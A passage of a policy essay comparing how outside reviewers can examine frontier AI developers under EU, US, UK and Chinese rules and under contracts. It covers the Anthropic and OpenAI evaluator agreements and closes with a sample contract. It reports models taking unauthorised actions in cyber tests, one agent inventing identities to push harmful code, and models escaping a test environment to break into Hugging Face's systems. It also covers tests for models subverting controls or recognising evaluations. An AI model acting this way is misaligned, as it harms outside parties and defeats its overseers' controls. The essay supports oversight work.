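Only the Commission and its experts can use the powers in Articles 91 and 92. The Act does not require a developer to hire a private reviewer, and its preamble accepts internal as well as external testing. The duty to use outside reviewers comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote with the Commission's support and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing the code is optional, but a developer can follow it to show that it is complying with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

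Signatories to that chapter promise to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for each systemic risk, unless the model is similar to, and at least as safe as, one they have already assessed. They are also excused if they looked for a qualified evaluator early enough, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found none. In that case, they must treat the missing review as an extra source of uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable.

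The second exception is a sensible response to a shortage of reviewers, since the developer can go ahead but can't act as if an outsider had approved the model. But it is easy to abuse, because a developer could offer a short contract with heavy redaction rights, which may deter every good reviewer, and then use the exception.

After a model's release, signatories must give independent evaluators free access to its most capable version, and to a version with few safeguards, unless the exception for similar models applies. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who test in good faith and publish their results, provided the evaluators meet conditions such as allowing time to fix a dangerous flaw. This comes closer than Articles 91 and 92 to protecting private reviewers. But the developer still selects its evaluators before release. An evaluator who is turned away has no personal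 right to access the model, though it can complain to the Commission, which can consider the broken promise when judging whether the developer complies with the Act.

### California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and to check whether their safeguards work. With each new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and disclose how far third-party evaluators were involved.

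A company can satisfy both requirements by writing that it used no outside evaluator. SB 53 gives reviewers no right to enter a company's premises, read its files or question its staff. A company that dismisses its reviewer during a review does not have to announce it. The disclosure still reduces the problem of silent exits, because a Californian reader can learn whether any outsider was involved, though not what the outsider thought.

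If a large developer promises outside review in its framework and doesn't keep the promise, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. This makes voluntary policies more binding than they look, but it may also lead companies to promise less. A company can drop the promise if it publishes the new version of its framework within 30 days and explains the change. The maximum penalty for a violation would also be only 0.05% of the $2 billion that the firm stood to earn in the invented release decision.

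SB 53 covers models that a company uses only internally. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, unless they agree on another schedule. The act doesn't give the office power to send an inspector to check the summary.

SB 53 also gives some protection to employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a serious danger. METR is not among those recipients, so an OpenAI researcher worried about a model could rely on the law when writing to the attorney general, but probably not when giving the same document to METR.

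California's legislature has considered stronger rules. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual audits by independent third parties. A draft of SB 53 would have required them from 2030, but the legislature removed the requirement before passing the bill.

### New York

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Hochul and the legislature agreed to amend it to follow California's law closely. Developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Like California, New York asks developers to describe any use of outside assessors but does not require it.

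The amended act also sets up an office for AI developers inside the Department of Financial Services, which examines state-chartered banks. The office's staff will work beside people who know how to examine reluctant institutions, which may help. But being in that department doesn't by itself give the office a bank examiner's powers over AI developers.

### Washington can withdraw a model

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require developers of the largest models to give the US federal government the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

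Trump's June 2026 order called for a voluntary framework under which the government could see top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", and the government may classify the benchmarking behind the decision (Fortune, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026). The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank.

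A developer outside the small group that officials briefed may therefore not know whether its next model will be covered. If the government tests a model and finds it acceptable, a private reviewer such as METR can't examine the tests. The framework also gives METR no known right to have the government consider faults that METR finds.

On 12 June of the same month, the Commerce Department used export controls, the rules on sending sensitive technology abroad, to make Anthropic withdraw its Fable and Mythos models. Lawfare reports that the models returned on 1 July. OpenAI then agreed to the government's request to start GPT-5.6 with a limited release. Lawfare considers the result a licensing system in practice.

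Outside reviewers had no part in this power to stop a model. Export law wasn't written for judging whether a safety plan is sound, and a developer's critics can't use it to request a decision or read the reasons for one. A bank supervisor normally has an examiner's report to act on, but in June the American government could remove a model from the market without anyone like a resident examiner inside the company.

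### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's preferred term for AI). In it, the companies made a direct promise about outside review.

Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes much of the text. Each company is to have internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and an internal team to check those controls. The company must also partner with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", who assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". The internal and external auditors both report to an independent committee of the board, which is supposed to make sure the company fixes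 any problems.

The reporting line is the best part of this design. It resembles the one American law requires for financial auditors, and it has the auditor report to someone other than the author of the safety plan. The design also covers training, so the auditor could examine a model before anyone outside the company uses it.

The auditor answers a much weaker question, and an honest answer could mislead the public, as PwC's assessments of Facebook did. A good auditor might insist on asking whether the controls are sufficient, but the company could object that this goes beyond the Accord.

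No law enforces the pledge. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements, and that Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. The pledge allows that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into laws or regulations. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei told reporters the pledge was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as the companies accepting responsibility.

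Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Such a board might resemble the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which pressed for Team B. That board, however, was asking about agencies the president already directed. Trump could give a new board his attention and his staff, but it would need a statute before it could demand an AI company's files.

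### An auditor by New Year's Eve

The government has since set deadlines for the promises. In October its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told the labs to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). On 3 December the task force met the six companies, with SpaceX now representing xAI, which it owns. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists what they agreed.

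| By the end of | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | To set up its own model-safety team, appoint an outside auditor, and publish a plan and timetable for technical controls |
| January 2027 | To bring in minimum standards for the controls, and to try to have independent directors review its compliance |

The companies had four weeks to hire an auditor, but there is no deadline for finishing the audit. The auditor could start a month before the minimum standards exist, which would help because it could criticise them while the company is still writing them. But the board committee is due to meet by the date the standards are due, so it may review compliance before the auditor has tested anything.

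The wording on the board meeting is also softer than the rest. In the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies "aim to" hold the meeting. OpenAI and Anthropic already work with outside evaluators and might meet the December deadline without hiring anyone new.

The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs the task force. He is therefore responsible for a programme to have outsiders check AI companies, as well as for the government's intelligence estimates, for which a 2004 law requires a process for alternative analysis. Clayton also ran the SEC from 2017 to 2020 and knows how American law treats financial auditors. So far, AI auditors have none of the legal supports that financial auditors have. A company that loses its AI auditor has no legal duty to announce the loss, and the auditor has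 no duty to tell the government about a danger the board ignores.

The companies still have reasons to comply. In June the government forced one of them to withdraw two models, and none would want to be next. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives consumers about its practices, as it did with Facebook, and might do so if a signatory falsely advertised an independent audit. Anthropic is a listed company, so its investors could sue over a similar false claim. These measures would punish the company but would not restore a dismissed auditor's access.

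### Mythos 5.1 and the British institute

The UK AI Security Institute has government funding, skilled staff and long experience of testing frontier models, but it needs a developer's consent to test a model before release. In September 2026 Anthropic withheld that consent for Claude Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that the decision caused concern inside the institute and the wider government.

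Anthropic had worked unusually closely with government researchers. A year earlier, it had described giving them models at several stages of development, versions it did not offer the public, and information about its internal security. The researchers looked for ways around its safeguards, and Anthropic changed the safeguards in response. Testing after release can still find such weaknesses, but by then people may be using the model with the faulty safeguards.

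Anthropic's reason for refusing is unclear. It was offering Mythos 5.1 only to selected American organisations, because others might misuse the model's cybersecurity and biology capabilities. This restriction can't fully explain the refusal, since Mythos 5 had been under a similar one and Anthropic let the institute test it.

Another possible reason is that models took unauthorised actions during those earlier tests. Weeks before the new release, the institute reported 19 such actions in 10 of 122 cyber test runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In one case, an agent made up identities to try to persuade the maintainer of a genuine open-source project to accept harmful code. The maintainer rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off the developer's cyber safeguards. Anthropic afterwards paused some outside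 cyber evaluations and tightened its containment.

A cautious company might delay further tests until it had made them safe, but a company that disliked the findings might also delay them and cite safety. An outsider can't tell which motive is real, and there is little evidence that Anthropic was punishing the institute. Ticong notes that neither side had described the relationship as over.

British law did not require Anthropic to give a reason for declining. The government had promised in July 2024 to legislate for developers of the most powerful models, but the institute still had no statutory right to test those models when Anthropic declined. If a resident nuclear inspector reported an incident, the operator would probably argue about the causes but could not respond by keeping the inspector out of the next reactor.

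Parliament could pass a law making testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a developer offering a model only to American organisations might reasonably argue that the law didn't apply because it wasn't selling there. The United States, where Anthropic trains its models, is in a much better position to demand access.

### China

China's government has broad powers over generative AI services offered to the public in China. Under interim rules in force since August 2023, a provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm. Officials can inspect the provider. It must explain the sources and types of its training data and how its algorithms work, and give the inspectors technical help.

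The provider may assess itself or hire a third party. Much of the assessment concerns whether the service produces forbidden content, including political content, so it overlaps only partly with the dangers covered in a Western developer's safety plan. The 2023 rules also exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in China.

China's rules give the state extensive power to inspect, but they give a private reviewer almost no independent standing. The reviewer has no right to choose the questions, resist dismissal or publish a finding that officials would prefer to keep quiet.

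### The six powers compared

Measured by the six powers of bank examiners and nuclear inspectors, the Commission is well ahead of the others.

| Power | European Commission or its experts | California's authorities under SB 53 | UK AI Security Institute | Auditor under the White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter | No, but can demand access to the model | No | By agreement | By agreement |
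| Obtain records | Yes, including source code | Risk summaries and incident reports | By agreement | By agreement |
| Question staff | Through a dialogue with the company | No, but some staff may come forward | By agreement | By agreement |
| Stay despite the company's objection | Yes | No review to continue | No | No |
| Report to someone with authority | Yes, to the Commission | Yes, to the attorney general | To ministers, who have no special power over releases | To a committee of the board |
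| Compel a response | Yes, by orders and fines | Penalties of up to $1 million, through the courts | No | No, though the committee should see that problems are fixed |

The Commission's column describes only what it may do. American bank supervisors had even more powers and still failed to act on Silicon Valley Bank's problems. The Commission's enforcement powers were four months old in December 2026, and they will matter only if it employs or appoints people who can understand a frontier model and is willing to displease a large American company.

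### Should the law require outside review now?

Developers say they support outside testing. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that after Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, published a proposal in July 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark wrote that "everyone at the frontier of AI agrees" third parties should test AI systems. If the companies mean this, a law would burden them little and would protect each of them from a competitor that skipped the review. It would also cover careless developers that would never volunteer. But endorsing testing in general is easier than accepting a reviewer the company did not choose. The Trump administration has also resisted anything like "an FDA for AI", a regulator that would approve models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines.

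Opponents of a compulsory rule can point to the shortage of qualified reviewers. METR's autumn investigation at Anthropic took about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, or about 28 person-weeks. Four such investigations a year at each of the Accord's six companies would take about 14 full-time people. But METR mainly studied one subject, the speed of AI research. Reviews that also covered misalignment, security and misuse at the same depth might need nearly 60 people, far more than METR's whole staff.

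Ordinary audit firms could supply more people. Two executives from that industry have argued that the Accord needs rules for auditors, and both would gain from a larger market. Desai (2026), who runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments, asks in *Schellman CEO* who will audit the AI auditors. Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN argues in a Federal News Network commentary, *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), that a credible market would keep careless auditors from undercutting careful ones.

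Their interest in the outcome doesn't make this wrong. A law that forced every AI developer to buy a review by next year, without checking the reviewers, could create a market for cheap, lenient audits like the one in Gujarat. But the six companies have already agreed to hire auditors by the end of December, and there is no public standard for who qualifies. Delaying legislation until there are enough good reviewers won't prevent bad audits in the meantime, and it might let the companies' first choices become the accepted standard.

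A harder problem is that AI researchers still disagree about how to tell whether a model is hiding its aims, whereas accountants can compare a company's books with rules that took decades to write. If a legislature wrote today's tests into law, companies might have to keep running them long after models had learned to recognise them. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) makes a related criticism of OpenAI's proposal for a federal framework. It argues that the proposal reads as a list of duties, but that these have to happen in sequence, and that important ones, including third-party audits, depend on prerequisites the proposal does not state.

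Fortune reports that some smaller developers fear rules negotiated between the government and a few large companies will entrench those companies. A compulsory review could do this if it cost a start-up as much as it cost Google. A revenue threshold like California's $500 million is one way to avoid the problem, but it would exempt a small company with a very dangerous model, so a legislature might want to add a test based on what the model can do.

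These objections are much weaker against a law on access than against a law on approval. The NRC's access rule for nuclear inspectors is only a few lines long and doesn't specify how to test a reactor. A legislature could similarly require large developers to admit a reviewer, forbid them to dismiss one without public notice, and let the reviewer take serious findings to a regulator, without deciding which tests are best. Reviewers would still be scarce, so the law might have to start with the few largest developers.

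A law requiring a reviewer's approval before a model launches would need far more agreement on methods. The confidence interval of METR's main benchmark estimate at Anthropic ran from well below the company's threshold for research acceleration to well above it. Under such a law, a company's right to release its product could depend on which end of that range a reviewer found more convincing.

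## How much of a regulator's power can a contract supply?

Until a legislature passes an access law, a reviewer can enter most AI companies only by agreement. In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI let several outside reviewers work on their premises, mostly on better terms than such reviewers had gotten before.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reprints excerpts from the company's contracts with outside testers. Under these earlier terms, a tester had to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything. The tester's own work, the output of unreleased models and the terms of the agreement were all confidential.

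The first reviews on company premises were also small. In March 2026, according to GovAI, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities the company had not known about. That summer METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI after its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. The investigators could not question the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. The incident was so large that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

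### What the companies agreed to

Anthropic made the broadest offer. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six METR employees can use Anthropic's internal tools and systems almost as freely as the company's own risk assessment team. That article and *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) both report that Anthropic can require some redactions but can't veto what the six publish. Five days after the announcement, Jurkovic and colleagues published their review of Anthropic's misalignment argument under older terms that gave Anthropic a veto.

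Losing the veto limits Anthropic less than it seems to, because a company that can redact evidence does not need to block a report. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about research acceleration in November, but not most of the evidence for them. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which tests for biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

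OpenAI divided the work among four organisations. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, names them as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies what goes on inside AI models.

Apollo is sending six people for four months to find out whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the company's controls. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the four claims they will test. OpenAI claims that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that anyone reading a model's reasoning could detect it. Apollo will see training data, monitoring records and checkpoints (copies of a model saved at points during its training).

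METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures the company's tests and monitors may have missed. OpenAI chose the run, but METR sets its own priorities within it. The two have also provisionally agreed on a test of OpenAI's monitoring. Transluce has six weeks to judge how well OpenAI's alignment tests detect behaviour such as deception.

Goodfire will have a different role, helping to monitor and debug training runs. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It may make the models safer, but the public should not count it as a fourth independent review.

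| Term | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo | OpenAI and Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk staff | Selected models, training records, monitoring systems and researchers | A handful of models, selected alignment tests, past transcripts and safety case documents |
| Company's control over the report | Can require some redactions | Can request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Can request redactions of non-public information; no public results on internal-only models |
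| What the reviewer can disclose about limits | Whether Anthropic redacted anything and whether findings depended on it | How redactions affect the conclusions, and any refusal by OpenAI to confirm what employees said | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and how this affected the conclusions |

The rights in the last row are the biggest improvement on the 2025 contracts. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls them "meta-transparency" rights and treats them as essential to the deal. They let readers judge how much to trust a favourable report, but they don't give the reviewer any more access.

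### Who approves the reviewer's staff, and who pays

OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee before the pilot starts, and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. Any company would want to check people who will have access to its most valuable secrets. The risk is that OpenAI could read "conflict of interest" broadly enough to exclude well-informed evaluators who have publicly criticised it. A bank cannot choose its examiners, because the Comptroller appoints them.

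Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and supplies devices and a workspace. In its 2025 post, OpenAI wrote that it offers to pay all its outside assessors, that some decline, and that payment never depends on the results. These terms rule out paying for a favorable result, but assessors can still feel pressure to please the company so that it hires them again. That was the pressure that mattered in Gujarat, where auditors knew that the factory would choose who got the work next year.

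### Conversations with employees

The most restrictive part of Apollo's agreement covers contact with OpenAI employees. OpenAI approves in advance which employees can talk to the assessors. If another employee approaches Apollo, its staff must inform OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo also can't publish anything based on a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently.

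Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that staff switched off a monitor for a week during training. Apollo could check the monitoring logs for a gap and, if it found one, publish the finding, subject to OpenAI's redactions. If the logs didn't settle the matter, Apollo would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could publish the refusal and explain how it limited Apollo's conclusions, but readers might never learn that the request concerned a monitor.

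Requiring confirmation is defensible, because employees misremember things, repeat rumours and sometimes have grudges, and a careful reviewer would look for a second source anyway. The list of approved employees is harder to defend. An engineer who is worried about a manager's decision probably won't raise it with Apollo if Apollo has to report the approach to the company first. Nuclear inspectors can speak to workers in private for this reason.

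The rule also conflicts with what OpenAI has asked its assessors to do. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants them to check, among other things, whether its teams followed the conditions in a safety case. A written record shows what people were supposed to do and some of what they did, but a reviewer usually has to ask someone who was there about the rest.

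Employees have little legal protection if they speak without the company's permission. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI, who thinks the law probably shouldn't protect employees who take company information to a private third party. His position is fair, because a general right to give company secrets to any outsider would be easy to abuse. A contract could create a much narrower right to share secrets with one named reviewer who has already promised to keep them.

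### Models that OpenAI never releases

Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish any results about that model. Its full findings will go to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee.

The committee may well be the right audience for the details, but the public gets the least information about the models it can't test for itself. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests worked well on released models and badly on the internal one, its public report could include only the finding about released models.

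Restrictions can be less drastic. In its pilot earlier in the year, METR could publish its conclusions about four companies' internal models.

### Appeals

Transluce's appeals over access or redactions start with its contact at OpenAI and can go up to executives and the committee. This is valuable because the people whose work Transluce is criticising don't have the final say. However, everyone who can hear an appeal is part of OpenAI or the foundation that controls it. If the committee sides with management, Transluce can publish the fact that OpenAI refused its request, but it can't appeal any further.

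GovAI recommends a similar escalation process for every developer. A named senior employee would be accountable for reviewing the findings, and serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or an equivalent body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company would also have to publish which recommendations it will adopt and report on its progress, a duty that Transluce's published terms don't mention. GovAI also thinks that particularly serious concerns should go to a government body if everything else has failed.

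### Altman's promise

On 12 September, Sam Altman promised to give independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems, as Anthropic had already promised for its own. The November agreements do not provide that access. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. She added that "nobody has access to internal Slack", the messaging system where employees discuss their work. An assessor reading Slack would see what worried staff before anyone wrote it up for outsiders.

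In September, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that outsiders need the same access as employees, because incidents like the one at Hugging Face begin early in a model's development and a test of the finished model can't catch them. A day later, its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that without the necessary access, such evaluations "may not amount to much". Seven weeks after that, Apollo accepted access limited to an agreed scope, a lower standard than the one it had set for itself.

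The pilot covers training and internal use, which meets much of the objection to testing only finished models, so Apollo did not simply abandon its principles by accepting it. Apollo also called its announcement *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, which avoided suggesting that it already had what it wanted. But the episode shows how weak a reviewer's bargaining position is. Apollo had publicly described what it needed, OpenAI offered less, and Apollo's only alternative was to stay outside the company.

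In response to critics, OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluations currently have no standards and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and can get formal statements about things they learn informally.

Standards are lacking, but that mainly excuses uncertainty about what assessors should test and how. It doesn't explain why they can't read Slack. Cotra made a related complaint in September, that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature while the science of losing control of AI is so immature. But the company already knows what its own safety researchers can see, and Altman had promised outsiders similar access. Anthropic had also given METR nearly the same access as its own risk staff a month earlier, despite the same lack of standards.

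A better defence would be that OpenAI wanted to try out limited access before granting more. Admitting four organisations at once risks more leaks than admitting one, and OpenAI had just dismissed three people for allegedly sharing information with outsiders. Readers can test this defence when OpenAI and Transluce begin a more complete assessment, with broader and deeper access, which they intend to do in early 2027, although they have not settled the details. Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI voluntarily admitted credible assessors who are doing valuable work. But he suspects that OpenAI is retreating from Altman's earlier and much stronger pledge, because it presented the programme as a way to meet its White House Accord commitments and did not mention the pledge.

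### Common standards for reviewers

A reviewer that negotiates alone can lose the work to one that asks for less. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators, has published a standard called AEF-1, which sets minimum operating conditions for their work. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot. Documenting conditions this way makes reviews easier to compare. The standard would give reviewers more bargaining power if they all refused to work below the minimum, because a company would then have to meet it or go without a credible review. But reviewers would have to enforce this themselves, and each would be tempted to make an exception to get access to an important model.

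A reader can also mistake a narrow review for a thorough one, as Facebook's users could have done with PwC's assessments. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and dozens of colleagues, proposes four AI Assurance Levels to prevent this. At level 1, which the paper describes as the highest level practiced when it was published in January 2026, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Level 2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a look at risks across the whole company. At level 4, the auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at level 3 or 4.

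METR's access at Anthropic is good enough for parts of a level 2 audit, but its November assessment covered only one subject rather than the whole company. Transluce's pilot is closer to level 1, because OpenAI decides which tests and transcripts Transluce sees. These are rough judgments, and reviewers who grade their own work will be tempted to grade it generously. The proposal therefore includes a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The government would approve the nonprofit's standards, and the nonprofit could penalize bad auditors, for instance by withdrawing their accreditation. A contract can't create such a body, because a reviewer that lost its accreditation could still work for any company willing to hire it.

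The proposal also recommends that audit findings state the assumptions they depend on and expire automatically when those assumptions stop being true. If a reviewer approved a safety plan on the condition that a certain monitor covered all internal agents, the approval would lapse when the company removed the monitor. The contract would need a clause requiring the company to tell the reviewer about the change.

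### Conflicts of interest

*Frontier AI Auditing* calls for auditors to disclose their financial relationships and for cooling-off periods when people move between companies and auditors in either direction. Without a cooling-off period, an assessor might go easy on a company in the hope of a job there. OpenAI's protocols for the November assessments also include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

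Goodfire's possible conflict of interest is unusual because it involves the whole organisation. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is a good sign of Goodfire's independence. But a rule that stops an assessor from taking a job at OpenAI for a year would do little if OpenAI could buy the assessor's employer the next day, so the cooling-off period should also cover acquisitions.

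Friendships are harder to regulate. SE Gyges objects to these social ties, which extend to METR's workplace, a shared research centre called Constellation that also hosts some AI company staff. Few people understand frontier models well enough to review them, and many of those people know one another, so holding reviewers strictly to the rules for accountants might leave nobody to do the job. METR's policy, which it enforces itself, is to reduce conflicts where it can and disclose the rest in its reports. A company could strengthen this policy somewhat by making disclosure a term of the contract, but a company that benefits from a friendly reviewer has no reason to do so.

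### Pooled funding

Companies could pay into a common fund whose trustees would choose and pay the reviewers. This is the remedy from Gujarat, and it addresses the reviewer's fear of losing a client.

The cost would be small. The four investigations a year at each of six companies, described earlier, would need about 14 people. If each person cost $500,000 a year, an invented but generous figure, the fund would need $7 million. Much broader reviews would require 60 people and cost $30 million, or $5 million per company, and the firm in the invented release decision stood to earn 400 times that amount from one model.

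METR and Transluce take no payment for these assessments, so a fund would help them hire people more than it would make them independent. The larger benefit would come from letting the fund's trustees choose the reviewer, provided each company promised in advance to admit whomever they chose. The trustees would enforce the rules on reviewers, but they could do little about a company that stopped contributing. That risk would be lower if companies paid several years in advance.

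### Fixed terms and public notice

A fixed-term contract makes it harder to dismiss a reviewer after one negative report. A two-year term would cover several models, whereas a reviewer on a six-week pilot will soon be asking the company for more work. The protection weakens towards the end of any term. A ban on reappointment would prevent this, but it would also discard the reviewer's two years of experience with the company's systems.

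A court would have to enforce the term, and enforcement is where contracts are weakest. If a company denies the reviewer access, American courts normally award money for the reviewer's loss, but a nonprofit that charged nothing has lost very little that a court can measure in money. Judges can order the company to keep its promise, but they are reluctant to force two organisations to keep working together. The contract could specify a large payment for early dismissal, but courts won't enforce a sum much larger than any reasonable estimate of the loss. The model would probably also be out of date before a lawsuit ended.

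Permission to speak is much easier to enforce than a promised fixed term, because the reviewer can use it without going to court. If the contract lets METR announce that a company has ended a review, METR can publish the announcement, and the company would have to sue to stop something it had agreed to in writing. A clause requiring public notice of termination, like the notice American companies file when they change accountants, may therefore protect a reviewer better than a long fixed term. The two work best together, because a company looks worse breaking a promised two-year term than letting a six-week pilot end.

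### Insurers, lenders and investors

A company that doesn't want a reviewer can decline every contract described so far. But someone whose money the company needs could make review a condition of providing it. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that insurers could do this, and proposes that governments write audit requirements into their purchasing rules. An agency that buys AI services could then reject a developer with no recent audit.

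An insurer has a direct interest in finding out whether its client is safe, but only up to the amount it has insured. In the invented release decision, the model had a 1% chance of a catastrophe costing society $500 billion. If an insurer had agreed to cover the firm's first $1 billion of losses, its expected payout would be $10 million. A review that halved the chance of a catastrophe would save the insurer an expected $5 million and society an expected $2.5 billion. The insurer might pay for a modest review, but it would have little reason to press for an expensive delay.

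Lenders may have more influence than shareholders. A loan agreement commonly requires the borrower to supply audited accounts, and the lender can demand early repayment if the borrower doesn't. Lenders who finance an AI company's data centres could similarly require safety reviews, and notice if the company dismisses its reviewer. The lenders would enforce these terms themselves, but they could also waive them, and may not want to interrupt a profitable launch that helps the company pay its interest. Investors can demand the same terms before they put in new money, but they too may be tempted to waive them afterwards.

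### A sample agreement

The strongest of these ideas can fit into one contract. Suppose a developer called Northgate invites a nonprofit called Tern to review its risk reports and the models it uses internally. Northgate's board has a safety committee that can delay a release.

| Clause | What Northgate and Tern agree | Can a contract secure it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Questions | Tern assesses whether the safeguards are sufficient, as well as whether they work as described. It can add questions. | Yes |
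| 2. Access | Tern sees what Northgate's own risk staff see, including internal messages. Northgate gives written reasons for any refusal within three days. | Mostly. A court would be slow, but Tern can publish a list of refusals. |
| 3. Tern's staff | Northgate can reject a person only for a security risk or a financial or family conflict, with written reasons to the committee. | Yes |
| 4. Employees | Any employee can speak to Tern in private. Northgate will not ask who did, and will not punish anyone for it. | Partly. Employees can sue if the contract clearly gives them this right, but they have less protection than whistleblowers under a statute. |
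| 5. Tenure | The review lasts two years. Northgate can end it early only if an arbitrator finds a serious breach by Tern. | Partly. Northgate can still lock the door and pay for it later. |
| 6. Money | Northgate pays the full cost into an independent fund on signing and can't get it back. | Yes |
| 7. Redaction | Northgate can remove trade secrets and details that would help an attacker. A neutral expert settles disputes within ten days. Tern marks each gap and explains whether it matters. | Yes |
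| 8. Publication | Northgate has 14 days to comment, or up to 90 if it needs to fix a security flaw. Tern can publish its conclusions about internal models. | Yes |
| 9. Ending the review | Each side publishes a notice within four business days with the date, who ended the review, and whether they disagreed. | Yes. Tern can publish its notice whatever Northgate does. |
| 10. Reporting | The committee receives the full report. Tern can take an urgent danger to a named government office. | Yes, but the office need not act. |
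| 11. Reply | Northgate publishes a written answer to each recommendation within 30 days. | Yes, though the answer can be no. |
| 12. Release | If Tern reports a serious danger, Northgate waits until the committee has met and replied, for at most 30 days. | Only because Northgate has agreed to it |
| 13. Changes | The committee must approve any amendment. | Yes, against management; no, if the committee wants the change |

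Clause 13 exists because the two parties to a contract can agree to rewrite it. Without it, Northgate's managers could offer Tern a longer engagement in exchange for dropping clause 12, and Tern might accept. A bank can't make its examiner such an offer, because the examiner's powers come from Congress.

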